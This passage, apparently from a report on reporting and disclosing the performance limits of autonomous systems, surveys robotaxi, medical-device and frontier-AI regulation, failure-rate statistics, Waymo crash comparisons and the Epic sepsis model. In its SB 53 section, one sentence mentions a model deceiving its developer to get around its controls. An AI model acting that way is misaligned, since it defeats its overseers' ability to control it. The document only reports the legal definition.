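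However, the five days start only when the manufacturer, or NHTSA itself, decides there is a safety defect. In the Phoenix construction-zone case, Waymo reached that decision seven weeks after its first review. Waymo may have spent some of that time finding out what was wrong. A company can still delay its report by investigating slowly, but it risks NHTSA later accusing it of having known enough to decide sooner.

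A performance limit is a safety defect only if it poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and a robotaxi that waits ten minutes at a dark traffic light may only be a nuisance. There is no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive, so companies and NHTSA have to argue case by case about which limits qualify. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for these cars, with tests to measure them. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Once such a standard exists, the manufacturer would have to report a car's failure to meet it, even if no one thought the risk unreasonable.

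After a recall report, the manufacturer must also write to the owners, normally within 60 days. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022), which contains the rules in 49 CFR Part 577, requires the letter to describe the malfunction, any operating conditions that may cause it, and any precautions the owner should take until the remedy is ready. The letter is very nearly a limit disclosure as defined earlier, and the owner can act on it. For example, a driver who learns that lane-keeping fails in heavy spray can switch it off behind lorries.

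A company that owns its whole fleet, as Waymo does, has no other owners to notify by letter about a defect. If the defect is unlikely to cause a crash, the letter must describe the injuries it could cause to people inside and outside the vehicle, but nobody has to send a copy to the people outside.

### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may test or run driverless cars in the state. On 28 April 2026 it adopted new autonomous vehicle rules, some of which took effect at once while others are being phased in. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the country.

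Companies testing cars used to report "disengagements", the occasions when the self-driving mode failed or a test driver had to take over. Companies running a commercial service reported none. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, sets out the new reports:

- A *system failure* is a malfunction that stops the driving system from reliably doing its job. The company reports each case in which a test driver had to take over because of one.
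- An *immobilisation* is a stop in an active traffic lane by a driverless car that can't continue until a person drives it, on the spot or remotely. The report must give the length of the stop and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks, and note whether other cars of the same make stopped at the same time.
- *Hard braking* means slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) of speed. It counts only on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, and only for cars under a testing permit.
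- *Miles travelled* covers both testing and commercial service.

Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, whichever permit they hold, and must keep doing so if the federal government drops its own requirement.

These reports should make some limits much easier to see. The DMV had previously learned of immobilised cars from social media and the news. According to the briefing paper, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during the San Francisco blackout, and the city's dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Waymo's post about the blackout gave neither figure. Mileage is also the exposure data that NHTSA declined to collect, although a fleet-wide total won't show how often the cars encountered floods or dark traffic lights.

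The new measures work best for a system that has trouble and stops. A car that drives past the cones into a construction zone without detecting a problem might not brake hard, break down or get stuck, so the incident might not appear in any of these reports.

Police officers can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, says they can do this from 1 July 2026. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it as showing a clear danger of injury. The Assembly's paper points out that the rules set no penalty for a notice and don't require the police to send the DMV a copy, so the department largely relies on the company to hand over evidence against itself.

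Suspending a company's permit used to be DMV's only formal sanction, but it can now also restrict how the company operates. It can cut the number of cars, limit the hours, areas, road types or weather in which they operate, or require a person on board. It has since used this kind of power to keep Waymo off freeways. To have a restriction lifted, the company must send DMV data showing how it has dealt with the problem. Unlike a fine, this gives the company a commercial reason to explain the performance limit in detail.

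Companies must give firefighters, police and ambulance crews a plan that describes the car's operating domain and how to immobilise and move it, and must update the plan every year. The plan covers what to do once a car is in the way, but doesn't have to identify the situations the car tends to handle poorly.

### The EU AI Act and the UK Automated Vehicles Act

The EU's AI Act does more than most laws to distinguish a system's performance limits from incidents. Article 13 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a power grid, to give instructions to the organisation that will use it. In them, the provider must state how accurate the system is and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the provider must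 also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Together, these articles could support continuing disclosure, although Article 13 doesn't set a deadline for revising the instructions when monitoring reveals a new limit.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it finds a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and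 two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. Articles 72 and 73 concern the same high-risk systems, so in practice those duties won't matter until the same dates. As of December 2026, hospitals and employers therefore can't yet rely on any of the three articles for warnings.

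They won't cover driverless cars even then, because the Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's separate vehicle approval system and most of its provisions do not apply to them directly.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on whether companies tell the regulator the truth. Under section 24, a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle, or licensed to operate one without a person in charge, commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information when required to provide it. Section 25 creates a more serious offence when someone then dies or is seriously injured. Ministers will set the details of routine reporting in regulations, and the government plans to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

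The British offences cover omissions that crash-reporting rules handle badly. A company could report every crash on time and still leave out of its application for authorisation that the car often misses cyclists in low sun. That omission would be an offence if the missing information was relevant and required. This protects the public only indirectly, because the information goes to the government. The Act also gives drivers some protection against exaggerated claims by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse them about whether it can safely drive itself.

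### Medical devices

In the US, manufacturers of medical devices, including diagnostic software that counts as a device, must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Manufacturers usually have 30 calendar days to report after becoming aware of an event, or five working days if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports in a searchable database, with some details removed. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

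FDA's regulations go further than NHTSA's crash order by requiring reports of malfunctions before they hurt anyone. But the regulations define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Suppose FDA has cleared a program that finds nine out of ten fractures on X-rays. A hospital or manufacturer may not regard one missed fracture as a malfunction, because the program is expected to miss one in ten. If nearly all the misses are in small children, the program has a serious limit that could stay hidden because each miss looks normal on its own.

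A manufacturer would ordinarily need new clearance for each significant software change. Since December 2022, however, US law has let FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. FDA may require the plan to include labelling for safe use of the device as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. In its guidance, FDA also asks manufacturers to explain how they will tell users about updates.

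This is one of the few places where regulators have tried to deal with the problem Ferrario and Hatherley describe, in which an update leaves a doctor with outdated knowledge of a program's weaknesses. It covers only devices with such a plan, and manufacturers don't have to ask for one.

### Frontier AI models

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

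The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent regularly deleting customers' files wouldn't normally qualify.

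SB 53 also requires developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use, when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the public will get an anonymised summary of them once a year.

New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

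The EU already requires something closer to a limit disclosure for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers to give companies that build on their models enough up-to-date documentation to understand "the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules didn't affect this duty. A company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model should therefore learn about the model's known weaknesses, though its customers may not.

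### Liability for failing to warn

Even where no regulator requires a report, a US court may hold a company liable for failing to warn people about a danger it discovered after the sale. The best-known statement of this duty is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. A restatement isn't itself law, but state courts often adopt its rules. Iowa's Supreme Court adopted section 10 in 1999, in a case about a farmer injured by the falling wing of a cultivator. Other states recognise a narrower duty or none.

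Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. A reasonable person would do so if four conditions all hold:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. The seller can identify those who might receive a warning, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
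3. The warning can reach them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of providing a warning.

The words "reasonably should know" rule out deliberate ignorance as an excuse. The duty can arise even if the product wasn't defective when the company sold it, which suits systems whose weaknesses only appear in use. The drafters worried about the cost of finding customers years later, and the last three conditions limit the duty.

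A carmaker whose driver assistance often fails to detect stopped fire engines at night would seem to meet all four conditions. It has the crash data and knows, or can find out, who owns the cars. It can put a message on every dashboard for almost nothing, and a driver who reads it can take over when blue lights appear ahead. When the drafters wrote section 10, a manufacturer might have had to trace the third owner of a twenty-year-old tractor. Connected products make owners easier to warn, so it is harder for a manufacturer to argue that the duty does not apply.

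A firefighter standing beside the engine is in a weaker legal position. The carmaker can't identify everyone who may stand on a road at night, and a firefighter who knew about the limit could do little about a car arriving at 60 mph. The carmaker could write to fire departments, which might then park a second vehicle further back to shield their crews. It is uncertain whether a court would expect the carmaker to do this. The argument that it should would be stronger if the carmaker already had several such crashes on record.

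Section 10 applies less clearly to robotaxis, because a company that sells rides and keeps the cars may not count as having sold or distributed a product. An injured person could still sue for ordinary negligence and argue that a careful operator would have warned the public or kept its cars away. In any such suit, the claimant must normally show that the missing warning caused the harm. A lawsuit also comes too late to prevent the claimant's injury, though the prospect of one may persuade other companies to give notice.

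The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states had to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A court deciding whether a product is defective will consider its instructions and warnings. If the manufacturer still controls the product through updates, the court can also consider what happened after the sale. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose later if the cause was an update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

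Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer can prove otherwise. A company may therefore have to disclose field data in court that it never shared before, even though the directive doesn't require it to announce a limit.

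### Who learns about the limit

The reporting rules compare as follows in December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA crash order | Named manufacturers and operators | Crash with the system engaged | 5 days if serious, otherwise monthly | NHTSA | Monthly data file with redactions |
| 49 CFR Part 573 | Vehicle and equipment manufacturers | Decision that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | NHTSA | The recall report |
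| California DMV rules | Permit holders | Crashes, immobilisations, system failures, police notices and others | 72 or 24 hours for police notices; others vary | DMV | What DMV publishes or releases |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | No publication required |
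| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Authorised companies and licensed operators | Regulations and official requests | Regulations will set it | Government | Government reports on overall performance |
| US medical device reporting | Manufacturers; hospitals for deaths and serious injuries | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA; for injuries, hospitals normally tell the manufacturer | Searchable database |
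| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if urgent | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier AI developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the new office |

Most of these rules require companies to report incidents to a regulator, but few require them to disclose limits to the people exposed. The main exceptions are recall letters, the instructions and model documentation under the AI Act, and labelling under some medical change plans. In each case, the recipient owns the product or uses it in their work. Patients, job applicants and pedestrians mostly depend on someone else to pass the warning on.

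Whether this pattern leaves a serious gap depends on what regulators do with the reports. A fair test is whether any rule required Waymo to warn road crews in Phoenix, where its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in April 2026. NHTSA's crash order applied only if a car hit something, and Part 573 applied only once Waymo had decided there was a defect. Letters to owners would have gone to Waymo, which owned the cars, and California's rules don't apply in Arizona. A court might later have found that a careful company would have called the highway department in April, but no reporting rule in the table required Waymo to do so.

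## Finding and measuring weaknesses in use

A company must find a limit before it can disclose it, and the reporting rules contain little guidance on how to do so. Finding and measuring a limit takes six steps: log the conditions the system encounters, set triggers for review, collect reports from outsiders, group the events by condition, find the cause, and estimate the rate. For example, a hypothetical company runs delivery robots in thirty hospitals. The robots are supposed to wait whenever a porter wheels a bed out of a lift, but occasionally one drives forward and blocks the bed.

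### Logging conditions as well as failures

The log should record every time a robot meets a bed at a lift, whether or not anything goes wrong. Each entry can be limited to the place, time, software version, lighting, what the robot detected and what it did. Full camera data is expensive to store, so the company might keep it only for suspicious events and a random sample of ordinary ones.

Many companies save data only from around the time of a failure. This is a mistake because they cannot tell how often the system handled the same condition successfully, so they cannot calculate a failure rate or compare the failures with successes.

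A log is also unreliable if the system that fails is the only source of information about the conditions. A car that doesn't recognise standing water will log a dry road. Some of the information should therefore come from elsewhere, such as a weather service, roadworks permits or the hospital's record of bed movements. If the hospital's record shows that the robots encountered 300 beds in a day but the robots logged only 200, someone should investigate the other 100.

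### Triggers for near misses, takeovers and remote help

Nobody can watch every trip, so software has to select events for people to examine. One trigger is a near miss, which engineers often define by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A robot two metres from a bed and approaching at one metre per second has two seconds left, and the company might review anything under 1.5 seconds.

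Another trigger is a human takeover, as when a nurse presses the stop button or a test driver grabs the wheel. A takeover doesn't necessarily mean the system failed, because a nervous driver may step in when the car was about to brake anyway. Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, that developers can analyse the takeover afterwards to assess what the car would have done without it.

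A request for remote help is often an early warning of a weakness. A cluster of requests at one type of junction, for example, can reveal a limit before anyone gets hurt. Waymo says its cars use remote assistance to get additional information in challenging or uncommon situations, but it doesn't give a rate for these requests on its public safety page.

A company should not depend on the system to report its own difficulties, because the system may not detect them. If outsiders keep reporting events that set off no trigger, the triggers are incomplete. The company should then review a random sample of trips that looked uneventful, plus extra trips from conditions where it already suspects problems.

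Triggers can also fail by going off too often. Reviewers who dismiss 99 out of 100 alerts may stop checking the remaining one properly, and a manager may raise the threshold to save work. If recorded near misses drop by half in the week the threshold changes, the drop is probably due to the new threshold rather than an improvement in the robots.

### Reports from users, police and other outsiders

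Outsiders notice things that a company's own categories leave out. Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) analysed four years of police records and found that the other driver had fled in 43 of 88 crashes involving Waymo cars. Experts suggested driver confusion and sudden braking as possible causes, while Waymo disputes that its cars are more prone to such incidents. Settling this would require a figure for how often drivers flee similar crashes with ordinary cars, but the records give Waymo a good reason to check its braking data.

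Each report needs a time and a place so that an engineer can find the trip in the log. Often no engineer looks for it, because customer service treats the report as a complaint, apologises and closes the case. Companies with this problem tend to learn about their systems' limits from the local news.

Another common error is counting each report as a separate failure. A single collision may produce a passenger's complaint, a police report and two filings with a regulator. Publicity also increases the number of reports. If complaints double after a television story while the logs show no change, more people are probably reporting the same number of events.

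### Grouping events by condition

Companies tend to sort events by outcome, with collisions in one file and blocked corridors in another. This can separate events caused by the same weakness, such as a robot bumping a bed and a robot freezing in front of one. When the events in a file share only their outcome, and the same surroundings recur across several files, the company should sort the events again by the conditions in which they happened.

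Suppose the hospital robots met a million beds in a year and failed to wait 20 times. The overall failure rate is one in 50,000 encounters, but 12 of the failures happened in the 40,000 encounters at lifts with a mirror on the back wall, where the rate is about one in 3,300.

| Where the robot met the bed (invented data) | Encounters | Failures | Failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts with a mirror | 40,000 | 12 | 3.0 |
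| All other lifts | 960,000 | 8 | 0.08 |
| All lifts | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.2 |

The robots are about 36 times as likely to fail at a mirrored lift as at any other. The average does not show this because mirrored lifts account for only 4 per cent of encounters. If the company expanded into hospitals without mirrored lifts, another million encounters at the lower rate would reduce the average from 0.20 to 0.14 failures per 10,000 encounters, even though the robots had not changed.

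The company can also divide the data too finely. If it sorts its failures by a hundred features that have no effect on them, such as the colour of the floor, about five will appear to matter at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Such patterns usually vanish in the next month's data, so the company should look for patterns in one period's data and test them on another's.

### Finding the cause

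Engineers can look for the cause by comparing failures with successes in the same condition and then changing one thing at a time. In the hospitals, they could cover a few mirrors for a month or replay the recordings with the reflections removed. Perhaps the robot mistakes the reflected bed for a second bed moving away from it. The company needs to know the cause to choose a fix and predict where else the robots will fail, for example in front of polished steel doors.

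The usual mistake in explaining a failure is to accept the first plausible cause, especially one that blames someone else, such as a hospital porter who pushed the bed out too fast. If a company identifies the wrong cause, its fix may pass every replay of the old failures while new ones keep occurring in the field.

### Estimating the rate

A count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system was used. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, went through the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and picked out the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 89, Cruise 50 and Zoox 10. These counts don't show that Zoox was the safest, because it may have driven much less, and only Waymo published its driverless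 mileage.

A growing fleet can also have more crashes each year even if its cars improve. Anyone who reports that incidents have doubled, or that there were "only ten", without giving the distance driven has probably ignored the effect of exposure on the count. The unit of exposure also has to suit the limit being measured. The robots' total mileage is almost useless for judging how they behave at mirrored lifts, so the company should count their encounters with those lifts instead.

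The 12 failures in 40,000 encounters give a rate of 3.0 per 10,000, but another 40,000 encounters with the same robots might easily produce 8 failures or 17. Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. For a count of 12, it gives a 95 per cent interval of about 6.2 to 21 failures, or 1.6 to 5.2 per 10,000. A quicker approximation, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, gives 1.3 to 4.7 here, which is too low at both ends. Kalra and Paddock use the approximation for more than 30 expected events and suggest an exact calculation for fewer.

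Suppose the company changes the software, and the robots get through the next 5,000 encounters at mirrored lifts without a failure. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3. So by what is called the rule of three, after *n* encounters without a failure, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

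For 5,000 encounters, the upper bound is 6 failures per 10,000, twice the old rate, so the fix is unproven. Even if the fix had done nothing, the company would have expected only 1.5 failures and would have had a 22 per cent chance of seeing none.

| Encounters since the fix, all clean | Upper bound on the rate, per 10,000 | Chance of this result if the rate is still 3 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 | 22% |
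| 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 20,000 | 1.5 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | practically none |

The company needs about 10,000 encounters without a failure to bound the failure rate at 3 per 10,000, and 100,000 to show that the fix has removed at least nine-tenths of the problem. If the robots meet 200 beds a day at mirrored lifts, those runs will take 50 and 500 days. A single failure would raise the first requirement to about 16,000 encounters. The old rate is also uncertain. If it was 1.6 per 10,000, at the bottom of the interval, a fix that did nothing would have had a 45 per cent chance of completing 5,000 encounters without a failure.

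Companies often declare a problem solved because the failures have stopped. It is a bad sign if the announcement gives the number of weeks without a failure but not how often the system encountered the situation that used to cause failures. If robots failed in mirrored lifts, for example, the company may have updated their software and also told them to avoid those lifts. Avoiding the lifts can be a good remedy, but the lack of failures is then no evidence that the new software works.

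These calculations assume that the encounters are independent, which they sometimes aren't. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars all relied on the same overloaded confirmation service, so their crossings were closer to one large test than to thousands of small ones. If all 12 robot failures had happened at one lift on one afternoon, the interval would greatly understate the uncertainty. The company should check whether failures cluster in time or place before it relies on the interval.

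### How many miles would demonstrate safety

Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to driverless cars in 2016, when Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The authors asked how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they did at least as well, and the answer depended on what exactly they had to show:

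- Without a single death, they would need 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher than the human one. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.
- To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent, they would need 8.8 billion miles.
- If they were in fact 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it.

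A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover the first distance, 275 million miles, and some 500 years to cover the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so demonstrating their rates takes far less driving. Instead of 275 million miles, the equivalent test would take 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

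In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, a safety researcher objects that the calculation ignores everything known about the car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. This approach seems more realistic, but the researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

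By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, roughly equal to the shortest of the three distances. At the 2013 death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would have been about three deaths if humans had driven that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatalities. Performance in individual conditions is even harder to measure. If one mile in a thousand runs through a construction zone, a fleet has to drive a thousand miles to get one mile of evidence about driving there.

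### What the robotaxi safety comparisons measure

Researchers can already compare less extreme outcomes. Waymo's Safety Impact page compares the crashes Waymo reported to NHTSA with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. An earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), applied the same method to 56.7 million miles of driving. The method also breaks the results down by type of crash. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where in each city its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figures because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

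Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off. The first figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The gap is so large that chance is a very unlikely explanation, even with so few crashes. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles was for detecting a much smaller improvement in a much rarer outcome.

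IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. It counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets where they operated.

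The averages hide large differences between crash types. On Waymo's page, airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 95 per cent, from an expected 241 to 12, but front-to-rear airbag crashes are down only 41 per cent, from 57 to 34. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 43 per cent of Waymo's airbag crashes, compared with 13 per cent of human drivers'. These figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault, so in many of them another driver may have hit the back of a Waymo. That could still point to a limit if, for instance, the cars brake when following drivers don't expect it. The crash type describes only how the vehicles collided, and an engineer would need to know the conditions to find out why.

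Results also vary by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average rate for the four cities, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly. The San Francisco figure deserves more attention because it is based on more driving.

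Other questions are beyond the reach of these comparisons for now:

- Both leave out freeways. IIHS's data come from before Waymo carried passengers on them, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to compare.
- Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages, and none of the cities has much snow.
- Waymo combines all its software releases. A new version could be worse in some condition for months before the total moved noticeably.
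- Both count only crashes, so they miss failures such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. In July 2026, the advocacy group Open Plans and a research programme at Hunter College compared Waymo's cars with New York's professional drivers instead of the average motorist. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* says that robotaxis may have serious crashes more often than these drivers do. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* puts Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times theirs. Comparing robotaxis with the drivers they would replace is reasonable, but the study set Waymo's record in other cities against driving in New York, and the researchers acknowledged discrepancies in the city's data.

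The study also relied on very few events. In one, described in the newsletter Changing Lanes, a Tesla driver going 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars, killing someone in one of them and pushing that car into a Waymo. This crash accounts for a third of the statistical case against Waymo, and without it the ratio of 1.5 would fall to about 1. A rate that depends so heavily on one crash can't show whether Waymo or human drivers are safer. Still, researchers shouldn't simply delete crashes that weren't the robotaxi's fault, since the human figures include such crashes too.

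### A sepsis predictor in hospital use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7 per cent.

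The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases (1,709), yet it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

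Much of the gap came from how each side defined success. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whose sepsis doctors have already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

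Results at health systems other than Michigan's varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external evaluations of the first model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, similar to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model ran in the background on the same patients and did worse at every site.

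The new version still has limits that its overall accuracy doesn't show. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so one hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. The model was weaker at the two specialist centres, probably because they see more sepsis that begins after admission, which is harder to predict. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

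The most serious limit is that the accuracy figures leave out some patients with sepsis. In the first hour of a visit, the model can't give a reliable score without a blood count. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so the AUC of 0.82 there reflects performance on only the other 70 per cent. A doctor in the emergency department needs to know both the AUC and the share of cases excluded, because no alert in the first hour may only mean that the blood count isn't ready.

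This study couldn't find every failure because it counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors missed a case, the patient would be counted as not having sepsis. The researchers also didn't test whether the model reduced deaths. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital check the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

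## Deciding which limits to disclose and when

A company that monitors its systems well will find more limits than people want to read about, so it has to choose which ones to disclose. It needs a rule for choosing that it can later defend to people it didn't warn about a limit.

### What makes a limit material

The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in securities law in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). It held that a fact was material if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important, because it feared that companies would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information".

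The people around an autonomous system face different decisions, unlike shareholders voting on a merger, who all face the same one. Whether a limit is material to a particular person depends on how severe the harm is, how often it happens, whether that person could avoid it once told of the limit, and whether the limit contradicts something the company said earlier.

The hypothetical hospital robots that sometimes block a bed at a lift with a mirror fail 3 times per 10,000 encounters. At 200 encounters a day, they block a bed about every 17 days. Most of these failures delay a patient by a minute. If one bed in a hundred carries someone on the way to emergency surgery, the robots will delay such a patient about once every four and a half years. A hospital would want to know about even this rare failure, because a porter with an urgent patient can easily avoid it by taking another lift or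 pressing the robot's stop button first.

The patient in the bed can't act on the same information, and a hospital without mirrored lifts has no use for it until a refurbishment adds them. The company should therefore ask whether a limit is material *to someone*. It should also be slow to conclude that nobody could have acted on a warning, since an employer or a regulator can often protect people who can't protect themselves.

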